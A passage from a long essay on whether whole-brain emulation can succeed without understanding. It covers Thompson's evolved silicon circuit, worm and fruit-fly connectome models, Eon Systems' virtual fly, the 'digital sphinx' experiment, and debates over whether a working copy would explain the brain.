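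He cites no study for this example, but a later preprint connects it to taste aversion. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, studied hindbrain neurons that release acetylcholine in the amygdala when an animal consumes something new and again when it later feels ill. In slices of brain tissue, acetylcholine made amygdala neurons more responsive to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal, and the effect lasted long enough to help bridge the delay between consumption and illness. Genetic experiments and experiments that controlled the neurons with light indicated that acetylcholine helps animals learn the aversion. Fleming and colleagues propose that chemicals acting through metabotropic receptors are well suited to this role because their effects last so long. If so, a model that treated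 acetylcholine as a brief signal would leave out the lasting effect that makes it useful for this learning.

### As many kinds of part as kinds of circuit

Byrnes draws two general arguments from his examples. The first compares how much work copying and reverse-engineering require. Let N be the number of kinds of part a copyist must measure, and M the number of kinds of circuit a reverse-engineer must explain. Copying looks easier if N is much smaller than M, as it would be if evolution had built many kinds of circuit from a few standard types of neuron, as engineers build many different machines from a few standard components.

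Byrnes suspects that N and M are roughly equal. He gives the example of the synaptic triad, found in the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain). It joins three neurons instead of the usual two, and one of them sends its output through a dendrite. He expects that the brain contains many more such oddities. He also thinks the size of the genome limits M to a few thousand at most.

A handful of oddities can't establish how large N is, and Byrnes offers his estimate only as a possibility. Which approach is quicker also depends on how much work each item takes. Measuring the response of a cell type might become a routine procedure that many laboratories do in parallel, whereas explaining a circuit requires someone to think of the right hypothesis. Copying could then be quicker even if N and M were equal. But Hanson's comparison with porting software relies on a short list of instructions,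 each used many times, and the argument weakens that assumption. A programmer writing an emulator for a console with thousands of different instructions, many of them undocumented, might well prefer to study the games.

### Errors that nobody can diagnose

Byrnes also argues that if the first version of a copy doesn't work, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it" until the simulation reproduces the right behaviour.

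Suppose someone models the oxytocin neurons using only their synapses. The model neurons fire one to three spikes per second, as they should, but they don't produce the bursts that drive the milk reflex. A modeller who has never heard of the reflex won't notice that anything is wrong. Even if the modeller does notice, the cause could be a wiring mistake, a wrong firing threshold, a missing input from another region or an undiscovered signal.

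Knowing what a part does helps a researcher decide how accurately to copy it. Byrnes applies this to gene expression, the process by which cells use their genes to make proteins. He thinks that most human learning happens at synapses, but that neurons also store some information through lasting changes in gene expression. Measuring these changes in slices of human brain would be hard, if it is possible at all. A researcher who knew what they did in a particular circuit could judge how much a copy would lose without them, and might find a simpler substitute. Without that knowledge, the researcher can't tell whether a mismatch matters or whether a good match is accurate enough.

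Byrnes supports this with the slow progress on the worm *C. elegans* and on the crustacean stomach circuit, where modellers had wiring diagrams and knew the behaviour they wanted. He argues that copying a brain without understanding it would be harder still, because the modellers would not know what behaviour to expect from most of its circuits. This is a fair criticism of the purest version of the plan. But Sandberg and Bostrom, and especially Koene, want to compare each piece of a copy with recordings from living tissue, which would give the modeller a target for each piece even if nobody knew what it was for.

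### Thompson's evolved circuit

An electronic circuit from the 1990s shows on a small scale how a copy can go wrong in this way. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 logic cells in one corner of a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. It had no clock and no components outside the chip to help it measure time. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones take a tenth of a millisecond or a millisecond to repeat.

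Thompson evolved the circuit rather than designing it. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a complete arrangement of the cells, and loaded them onto the real chip one at a time. It scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones, then bred the next generation from the better ones, with occasional random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

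Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. He first traced every path by which a signal could reach the output, which ruled out about half the circuit. Next he had a computer fix the outputs of cells at constant values, one after another, and undo the change whenever performance fell. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some had no connected path to the output, so according to the wiring diagram they could not affect it. Yet fixing the output of one of these cells, which led nowhere, severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

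Someone copying this circuit from its wiring diagram would naturally leave out the unconnected cells, and the copy would work badly. Including every cell but treating each as an ideal logic gate would not help much either. Thompson and a colleague later tried a digital simulation of the gates and a version built from separate chips, and neither could tell the tones apart. Engineers had designed the chip to be used as logic gates, and scale separation held for those uses, so the gates were the obvious level at which to copy the circuit. But scale separation failed for this circuit because evolution had selected only for the output, and the result relied on whatever the silicon happened to do.

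When Thompson loaded the final population of designs into a different part of the same chip, the design that had been best lost about 7% of its performance, even though its 1,800 bits were copied exactly. Another design came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

This is strong evidence that a complete wiring diagram can omit something essential, but weaker evidence that copying a circuit requires understanding it. Thompson found the important cells by trial and error, without knowing how they worked, and evolution repaired the moved circuit without anybody finding out what had gone wrong. Both procedures relied on a quick, reliable test of whether the whole circuit worked, and nobody has an equally good test for most brain circuits.

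Brains also differ from the chip in a way that makes them easier to copy. Thompson's circuit evolved on a single patch of silicon and worked perfectly only across the 10°C range in which it had evolved. Every animal grows a new brain, with its cells in slightly different places, so natural selection should remove designs that depend on the physical quirks of one piece of tissue. Thompson planned to get the same benefit by testing each design on about ten chips at different temperatures. Such robustness makes a brain less likely to depend on stray electrical effects between particular neighbouring cells. It doesn't justify leaving out the chemistry, because every lactating rat has the same system of dendritic release.

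### More measurement, better fitting and tolerance of noise

The simplest reply to Byrnes is that researchers can measure more, which works once somebody knows that a mechanism exists. A project starting today could look for oxytocin in dendrites or for active CaMKII, and include them in a model without a theory of motherhood or taste. Experiments can also reveal a mechanism before anyone has explained it. Part of the evidence that oxytocin acts within the hypothalamus came from injections. Tiny amounts of oxytocin made bursts more likely during suckling, and blockers stopped the bursts. But the biologists who ran these experiments already knew about the reflex and had a reason to test oxytocin. Measuring everything in the hope of catching unknown mechanisms would be much harder.

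Another reply is that the model can be corrected against recordings until it behaves properly. Rossoni and colleagues adjusted their model's settings to match the timing of spikes in real neurons, then held those settings constant and found that the model also reproduced results they had not fitted, including the effects of GABA. Fitting therefore works well when the model already contains the right mechanisms and only their strengths are unknown. Fitting can't turn a model that has only synapses into one that releases oxytocin from dendrites, although a flexible enough artificial network might learn to produce the same bursts by other means.

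The recordings must also cover the conditions in which the behaviour of interest occurs. Outside suckling, oxytocin neurons in lactating rats fire much like those in other rats, and they respond identically to an injection of cholecystokinin, a gut hormone that excites them. A modeller could match all of those recordings and still get a copy that never triggered milk release. A good match also does not rule out other mechanisms. Popescu, Buraei and colleagues (2019), in *Lactation induces increased IPSC bursting in oxytocinergic neurons*, found a sixfold increase in bursts of inhibitory signals arriving at these neurons during lactation. These bursts may also help to synchronise the neurons, but the 2008 model does not include them.

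Hanson would reply that brains tolerate noise, so a copy can survive many small errors. The oxytocin model partly supports him. The exact spacing of spikes needed to release oxytocin was not critical, a network of 3,000 neurons behaved much like one of 48, and the bursts continued over a fairly wide range of input. Removing the slow drop in excitability that follows heavy firing changed the shape of the bursts but did not stop them, whereas removing the priming stopped them completely. Tolerance of noise therefore protects a copy from slightly wrong values and from the loss of some mechanisms, but not others. The modellers could tell which mechanisms the bursts depended on because they had a working model to remove them from.

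Small errors can also add up when they all push in the same direction. Some cells in one corner of Thompson's circuit had so little influence that his automatic test detected no harm when it disabled any one of them. Once it had disabled them all, the circuit was noticeably worse.

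## What models of the worm and the fly have shown

Byrnes's examples show that a missing mechanism can ruin a copy, but not how often this would happen. The best evidence on that question so far comes from the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Researchers have built models from both animals' connectomes and compared some of those models with living tissue.

### Forty years of the worm's wiring diagram

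Biologists published a wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986. In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* pointed out that the diagram had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Earlier attempts to complete it had assumed, without justification, that a few of the mapped neurons were typical of others. Even so, researchers have had a usable wiring diagram for the worm far longer than for any other animal, but nobody has yet built an emulation of the worm that the field accepts.

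Several groups have built model worms that move. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, described an international project that combines simulated neurons with a simulated soft body moving through fluid. Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, modelled 279 of the worm's neurons, converted their activity into muscle forces and produced typical worm locomotion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) linked a detailed brain model to a model of the body and its surroundings, and their worm zigzagged towards attractive targets as real worms do. A 2026 review, *From small brains to smart machines*, describes such work as reproducing the shapes of neurons, the pattern of their connections, the arrangement of muscle fibres and the mechanics of a soft body. But modellers build those features in from measurements, so finding them in a model is only weak evidence that signals travel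 through it as they do through a worm.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through real worms. They bred worms whose neurons contain a protein that lets light activate them and a marker that glows more brightly when they are active. The worms were awake but could not move. Every 30 seconds, a narrow beam of light activated a single neuron for up to half a second while a microscope recorded the others. Using 113 worms, the team tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, either directly or through neurons in between.

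The wiring contained useful information, since directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs with almost no path between them showed a large one.

A signal can take many routes through the network, so Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole wiring diagram. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, estimated from gene expression whether it would excite or inhibit, and made standard assumptions about timing. The simulation predicted the sizes of the measured responses less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair would have. Its R² was below 0, the score for that guess, while a perfect prediction would score 1. The team then adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding any connections.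 Agreement improved but was still poor, which suggests that wrong values were only part of the problem.

Some of the missing signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small proteins that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally, and found that one neuron affected the other in a smaller proportion of pairs. In 53 pairs, the effect appeared in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. Some neuropeptide signals took effect in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them all as slow changes in the worm's overall state.

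The measured responses also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. This supports Koene's view that anyone copying a neural system should record what its parts do instead of inferring it from their structure. However, the team activated only one neuron at a time, so the atlas doesn't show how a neuron combines several inputs.

The genetic changes also slowed the worms to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their signals may have been abnormal. Some of the disagreement could also come from the simulation's assumptions about timing. Drifting chemicals may matter more in a worm, where distances are tiny, than in a large brain.

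### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Models built from wiring have done better in the fly. The program that Schons describes comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. All of its 127,400 neurons follow the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. A neuron's voltage, v, rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming spikes push it up or down, and it then leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. At other times it obeys two equations:

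dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here g is the combined push from recent input, which fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage responds. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, by the amount

w = (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × W

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign depends on which neurotransmitter the neuron releases, which software predicts from electron microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory (+1) and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory (−1). They also counted the roughly 7% that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, although these chemicals have more complicated effects.

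W, the strength of a single synapse, was the only number the team adjusted. They chose 0.275 millivolts because it made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. At this value of W, a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so connections with fewer synapses need several spikes close together. All the other values came from earlier work on flies, and the team did not train the model.

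In the model, the researchers make chosen sensory neurons fire and see which other neurons respond. They can also silence a neuron and see whether MN9 fires less. When they activated the sugar sensors at 100 spikes per second, MN9 responded strongly in every run. The model's behaviour depends on the fly's particular wiring, since MN9 responded strongly in only 1 of 100 runs when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

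The model also led to discoveries. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, but would not stop a fly from responding to very concentrated sugar. Shiu and colleagues confirmed both predictions by activating the neurons with light in real flies. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate that cell strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Someone who only counted the synapses would probably have expected both groups to activate it.

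### What the 91% figure measures

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 model predictions they could test were consistent with experiments. Typical predictions were whether a type of neuron responds to sugar and whether activating it makes the fly extend its proboscis. The figure doesn't mean the model reproduces 91% of the fly's behaviour or brain activity. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and prefer to look at broad differences between conditions.

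Much of the figure also comes from correct predictions that nothing would happen. In one experiment, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 caused extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92. More impressively, it identified 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false alarm. Excluding this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

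The model's predictions failed where its simplifications mattered. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but had no such effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which normally holds back the feeding circuit. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, so there is no activity for Phantom to suppress. The model also failed to predict the importance of a neuron called Usnea. When the team blocked a gene in Usnea that neurons need to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced, so it may rely on neuropeptide signals, which the worm simulation lacked.

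The model also depended more on its builders' choices than its single adjustable number, W, suggests. Changing W by 30% in either direction lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, to 85% or 88%. But glutamate can excite some fly neurons and inhibit others, and nobody can yet predict which at every connection. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory everywhere, bitter tastes and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding, and the rate of false alarms in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

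This is good evidence for Hanson's position within a limited range. The researchers specified which neurons sense sugar and which neuron moves the proboscis, and used the model to identify many of the neurons in between without a theory of how the circuit works. But they could set W and check the results only because biologists already knew a lot about feeding. The model also leaves out learning, hunger and memory, and the successful tests involved fairly direct responses to a stimulus.

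### Using a task to fill in missing values

Seeing motion is harder to model because it depends on timing. A motion detector has to compare the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier, so it matters how quickly each neuron responds. A connectome doesn't contain this information. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used machine learning to find the missing values:

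1. They assembled the wiring of 64 types of neuron from maps of small pieces of the fly's visual system. The system is very regular, so they repeated this wiring across a grid of 721 columns, which gave a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.
2. They gave every neuron of a given type the same unknown response speed and resting voltage. For each pair of connected types, they also left the strength of a single synapse unknown. This made 734 unknown values. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million.
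3. They showed the network video clips and trained it to detect how each part of the image was moving. A second network, the decoder, converted the neurons' activity into an answer. The decoder saw the activity at only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.
4. They produced 50 trained models and compared the best ten with recordings of real neurons from 26 earlier studies. They had not used any of these recordings in training.

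Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or to light getting darker. The typical prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also predicted that cells called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion, but that the cells that feed into them do not. Some predictions were wrong, such as how a cell called Tm4 responds to brief flashes.

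Lappalainen and colleagues then removed one source of information at a time. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted cells' preferences for brighter or darker light, but did badly on the direction of motion. Models trained on the task but given only a coarse map of which cell types connect also did badly. The models therefore needed both the detailed wiring and the task to predict responses to motion well.

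This result only partly supports copying without understanding, because the team knew that motion detection was one of the circuit's jobs, even though they didn't know how the circuit did it. Knowing what a circuit does is knowledge at the top of Marr's three levels. For much of the brain, nobody could write down a suitable task. The fly's visual system also does other things, so a model trained only to detect motion could be wrong about those.

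### Why the same wiring can produce different activity

A connectome can leave activity undetermined because the same wiring diagram can produce different activity at different synapse strengths, as a network of two neurons shows. Suppose the neurons excite each other through ten synapses each. At every step, each neuron's activity equals the other's previous activity times ten times the strength of one synapse. If both neurons start at 1 and the strength is 0.09, their activity shrinks by 10% per step and falls to about 0.12 after 20 steps. If the strength is 0.11, it grows by 10% per step and reaches about 6.7. At exactly 0.1, it stays at 1 indefinitely, so the pair could act as a memory.

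Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of the solutions that remain possible when the wiring is known but the properties of the neurons are not. They used an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for the brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The student had the same connections as the teacher but different properties for its neurons and synapses. They found that the shared connectome often did not determine the activity, even when the networks performed a specific task. A copy built from a perfect wiring diagram could therefore perform its task and still have the wrong activity inside it.

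The T4c cell in a real fly responds to upward motion. When Lappalainen and colleagues compared all 50 of their models of the fly's visual system, the T4c cell preferred upward motion in some, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The group with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the task, but the group with the opposite preference was only 0.4% worse, so performance alone would have given little reason to reject it.

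The two groups of models used different mechanisms. Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4c, had opposite roles in the two groups. In a real fly, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. The models that got these responses right also got T4c right, while the other group reversed all three. One measurement of a real T4c cell was therefore enough to choose between the groups and determine the roles of Mi4 and Mi9. Recordings of a few well-chosen neurons might remove much of the uncertainty that a connectome leaves.

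Sparse wiring also helps. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct their activity from the wiring and the task. When the networks had only 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between the reconstructed and original activity was 0.85. With 80% of the connections, it fell to 0.38. Adding rough measurements of connection strengths kept it above 0.9 in both cases. Real brains are sparsely wired, which is encouraging, but these test networks passed signals in one direction only, with no loops like the one between the two neurons above, where a small error can build up over time.

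### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In early March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more modest account.

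Eon had connected existing models. The brain was mainly the model by Shiu, who now works for the company, and the visual system was by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published physical simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program passed information between brain and body. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered virtual dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then read the activity of a few output neurons. One set the forward speed, two controlled turning, and others triggered grooming or feeding.

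Separate controllers, not the brain model, worked out how to move the legs. They had already learned to imitate walking flies. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, which coordinates the limbs. Eon used only a handful of these neurons and did not model the nerve cord.

Eon acknowledged that it had chosen by hand how strongly each output neuron would affect the body. It called the visual activity "decorative" because this activity had little effect on what the fly did. It also said that the model largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones, and that the brain's escape response was not yet connected to the body. The company warned against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce the fly's full behaviour.

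Some of the strongest criticism came from Koene's Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the foundation argued that the simulated body's walking controller can hide failures in the brain model, because almost any signal that switches the controller on will produce a realistic walk. The virtual world also presented one simple task at a time, so the fly often had only one sensible thing to do. The foundation wanted to know whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. It suggested checking whether the model has the internal compass that real flies use to keep track of their heading.

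In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, said that a random network connected to the body in the same way might also produce a walking fly. Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model did better than a random network. Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He said the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

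The video therefore adds little to the evidence in Shiu and colleagues' original paper, which compared particular neurons in the model with the same neurons in living flies. The video showed mainly that someone could connect the model to a body.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, had already begun a project to test how much a realistic walk can prove. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly. A worm has no legs and moves by wriggling, so nothing in its nervous system evolved to control walking.

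The sphinx's brain was a network of the worm's 302 neurons. Brunton and colleagues based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses, and its sign on the neurotransmitter the sending neuron releases. They did not train any of these values. The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the positions and movements of its legs and trunk. The team connected these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally detects.

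The team trained only the motor decoder, an artificial network they placed between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. It compressed the motor neurons' activity into 16 numbers and converted these into forces at 42 points on the six legs. The decoder learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, which was higher the more closely the legs followed recordings of real walking flies.

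The sphinx learned to walk realistically, with the right joint movements and coordination between the legs. Brunton and colleagues concluded that a model can behave like an animal even if its brain is biologically meaningless. They think the worm's network only supplied varied activity, which the decoder learned to turn into steps. Engineers do the same in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network untrained and train only the part that reads its activity.

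If a powerful learning program sits between a copied brain and its body, it can make up for almost anything that is wrong with the brain. This is a serious problem for the usual reply to doubts about missing details, which is that a copy is good enough if it acts like the original. The proposal to train a copy of a mouse on its recorded behaviour has the same problem.

In both the sphinx and Eon's fly, much of the skill in walking came from outside the brain model. The sphinx isn't a direct test of Eon's fly, though, because accounts differ on how Eon joined the fly's parts together. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used reinforcement learning, whereas Eon's own account describes hand-chosen links and controllers that had learned to walk by imitation.

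### Controls that the sphinx still lacks

eLife published the unrevised paper with three reviews on 17 August 2026. The journal's editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid, but all three reviewers wanted more analysis.

The first reviewer pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tested their claim that a random network would work just as well. The reviewer asked them to replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled version of the connectome and other simple systems. The shuffled version would walk worse than the original if the worm's particular wiring helped in some way, and equally well if it contributed nothing.

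The other two reviewers thought the worm's connectome might have helped. Worms move by rhythmic bending and flies walk in a rhythm, so the decoder could have been using the worm's rhythm-making circuits. Brunton and colleagues attribute the regular cycles in their model to signals from the moving legs. Because the controls are missing, nobody can tell which explanation is right. The third reviewer also doubted that the worm's connectome would work as well for a less rhythmic task, such as navigating by sight.

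None of this affects the main conclusion, because a single system that walks like a fly with the wrong animal's brain is enough to show that realistic walking doesn't prove a faithful copy. The missing controls matter for the stronger claim that any connectome would have worked. A convincing fly model would also need such controls. Shiu and colleagues ran one by shuffling their model's connectome, and the feeding response almost disappeared.

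Brunton's team knew that their model was nonsense because they had designed it that way. The third reviewer asked whether they could have judged from the trained model if it was meaningful, had they used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly. Its ability to walk would not have been enough evidence. They would have had to check its predictions about individual neurons against living flies, as Shiu and colleagues did.

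### What nobody has measured yet

Brunton and colleagues still expect virtual animals to become useful, provided that modellers connect the brain to the body correctly. This would require identifying thousands of sensory and motor neurons in the fly's connectome and finding out which muscle or sense organ each one serves. Eon's engineers had a related problem, because they knew that certain neurons make a fly turn but not how sharply it turns at a given firing rate. They suggested that more recordings from flies could help determine this.

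Other gaps lie within the brain itself. The microscope images behind Shiu's model don't show gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons. The model also lacks information about receptors, the effects of neuropeptides and how often each neuron fires without stimulation. The sphinx's first reviewer added that it is often unclear which quantities to measure, or in how much detail. The field is also small. In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

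Some worm modellers have begun to test their models against the new measurements of signals. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, describes a simulation of a core group of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The researchers stimulated the model neurons one at a time, as Randi and colleagues had done in living worms, and compared the resulting map of responses with the measured one. Without stimulation, the model's forward neurons settled at a higher level of activity than its reversal neurons, which suggests a built-in preference for crawling forward.

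## Two views of what a working copy would teach

No model of a worm or a fly is yet a full emulation. If researchers built a copy of a brain that behaved as the original would, they would still have to find out how it works. Some neuroscientists expect the copy to be the best tool anyone has had for doing that. Others doubt that a person could understand an explanation of the finished network, however good the tool.

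### The copy as an instrument

Sandberg and Bostrom call a finished emulation an "ideal test bed" for neuroscience. An experimenter could read every variable in it at any moment, or remove any part and put it back later. They could also save the copy's complete state, run the copy, then restore the saved state and run it again with a single change.

An experiment on a living animal cannot be repeated exactly, because the animal learns, tires and gets hungry between trials. Experimenters have to average over many trials and hope that these differences cancel out. If two runs of a copy start from the same state, with the same inputs and the same random numbers, any difference between them is due to what the experimenter changed. Such interventions can separate causes from mere predictors. However, brain activity may be chaotic, in which case even a trivial change will eventually make two runs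 diverge. The experimenter would then need to repeat the comparison from many saved states to find out what a particular change typically does.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram (2012) made the case for such an instrument in Scientific American while seeking up to €1 billion from the European Union for the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. Researchers would book time on it as astronomers do on large telescopes. One of his examples was the knockout mouse, which biologists breed without a particular gene to see what the gene does. Breeding the mice is slow and expensive, and it fails if embryos can't survive without the gene. In a simulated brain, the experimenter would delete the code for the gene and could repeat the test on the same brain at different ages and under different conditions. They could also follow the effects of a mutation from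 the protein to the cell, the circuit and the symptom. If the simulated symptom matched the real one, that chain would become a candidate explanation of the disease.

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave similar reasons in *How far are we from human brain simulation and what will it mean for science?* (2026). It expects a digital brain to allow "countless virtual experiments" without brain tissue, which is expensive and hard to obtain. It also expects one to help researchers find out which new drugs are safe and effective, but thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away. In his article, Markram projected a complete rodent brain for 2014 and a human one for 2023. But according to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, modellers have so far simulated only regions of the mouse brain in this way.

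Schons argues that a copy would be as easy to manipulate as a computer model and as realistic as living tissue, a combination that no other method offers. He expects building brains to lead people to understand them, and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." But Feynman claimed only that being able to create something is necessary for understanding it, so the remark doesn't support Schons's conclusion. Someone can create a thing without understanding it, as did the mechanic who copied a cash register gear by gear.

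The fly program by Shiu and colleagues provides better support. It has already led biologists to correct a mistaken belief about one group of taste neurons, but its prediction about the Phantom neuron was wrong. The reliability of results from a copy depends on how accurate the copy is, so researchers would have to keep checking the important ones in animals.

### Bonini's paradox

While Markram was seeking funding, Smithsonian Magazine's *Building a Human Brain* (2012) reported that many scientists objected to the project. Some thought the simulation wouldn't work, and others thought it would be no easier to understand than the brain itself. Modellers call the second problem Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, a business scholar who simulated companies on a computer. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, and a perfect model would be as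 hard to understand as the original.

One of Markram's own results illustrates the problem. In 2008 his group applied a simulated electrical pulse to a model of a small cylinder of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons. Spikes spread through the model and oscillated between its layers, as they do in slices of living tissue, although nobody had programmed them to. Markram wrote that the model had begun to work as an integrated circuit. The result was encouraging as a test of the copy, but it did little to explain the oscillations, which the group now had to explain in the model as well as in living tissue. Markram also wrote that the circuit had developed its own way of representing information, but activity that continues after a stimulus does not by itself show that the activity represents anything.

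Sandberg and Bostrom describe understanding as a compressed representation, in the experimenter's mind, of a system's important aspects. A one-to-one copy isn't compressed, so by this definition having one doesn't mean understanding the brain. The copy would lead to understanding only if it helped someone form a compressed representation.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that researchers start with the most detailed model as a "gold standard" and simplify it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changes. Any detail they could remove without noticeably changing the behaviour would be irrelevant to it, and what remained might be simple enough to explain. Rossoni and colleagues did something similar when they removed mechanisms from their model of the oxytocin neurons. Bonini's paradox, a serious problem for someone who only looks at a copy, is therefore less of a problem for someone who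 can experiment on it.

But there are far too many possible experiments to run them all. Silencing each neuron of the fly program in turn would take 127,400 runs. Silencing every possible pair would take about 8.1 billion runs, or 257 years on one computer at a second per run. Pairs matter because, as Markram notes, one neural system can compensate for another. If either of two circuits can produce a behaviour, the behaviour will persist when each is silenced separately, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Researchers therefore still have to come up with hypotheses about what to silence, even though a copy lets them test those hypotheses quickly.

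The plan also assumes that simplifying the copy will eventually leave something small enough to understand. That may be false for the abilities that make brains most interesting.

### Lillicrap and Kording's conjecture

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a trained network needs too much knowledge about the world for anyone to compress it into a form that still works and that people can understand. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that one in a famous song is red. Nobody is born knowing these facts or could work them out from a general principle. People recognise about 30,000 kinds of object and know something about each. A description would have to include all this knowledge to do what the network does, which would make it too long to grasp.

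Three rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, but Lillicrap and Kording argue that any short list of rules for Go leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Simplifying the description therefore makes the play worse, even if it leaves out only minor details.

Lillicrap and Kording also point to attempts to shrink trained networks. In 2019, engineers could not readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand. Researchers struggled to translate even simple networks that recognise handwritten digits into something readable. These results show only what the available methods could do. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a short description may exist, and suggest that researchers might also look for a proof that it doesn't.

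Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description like the one physicists have for gases. Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict how the gas behaves. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works because the atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, whereas each neuron may be unique and its present state may depend on events as far back as the animal's birth.

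They recommend studying how a network comes to work instead. For an artificial network, this means studying three things:

- the architecture, which is how the units are arranged and connected;
- the objective, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce;
- the learning rule, which determines how each weight changes after an example.

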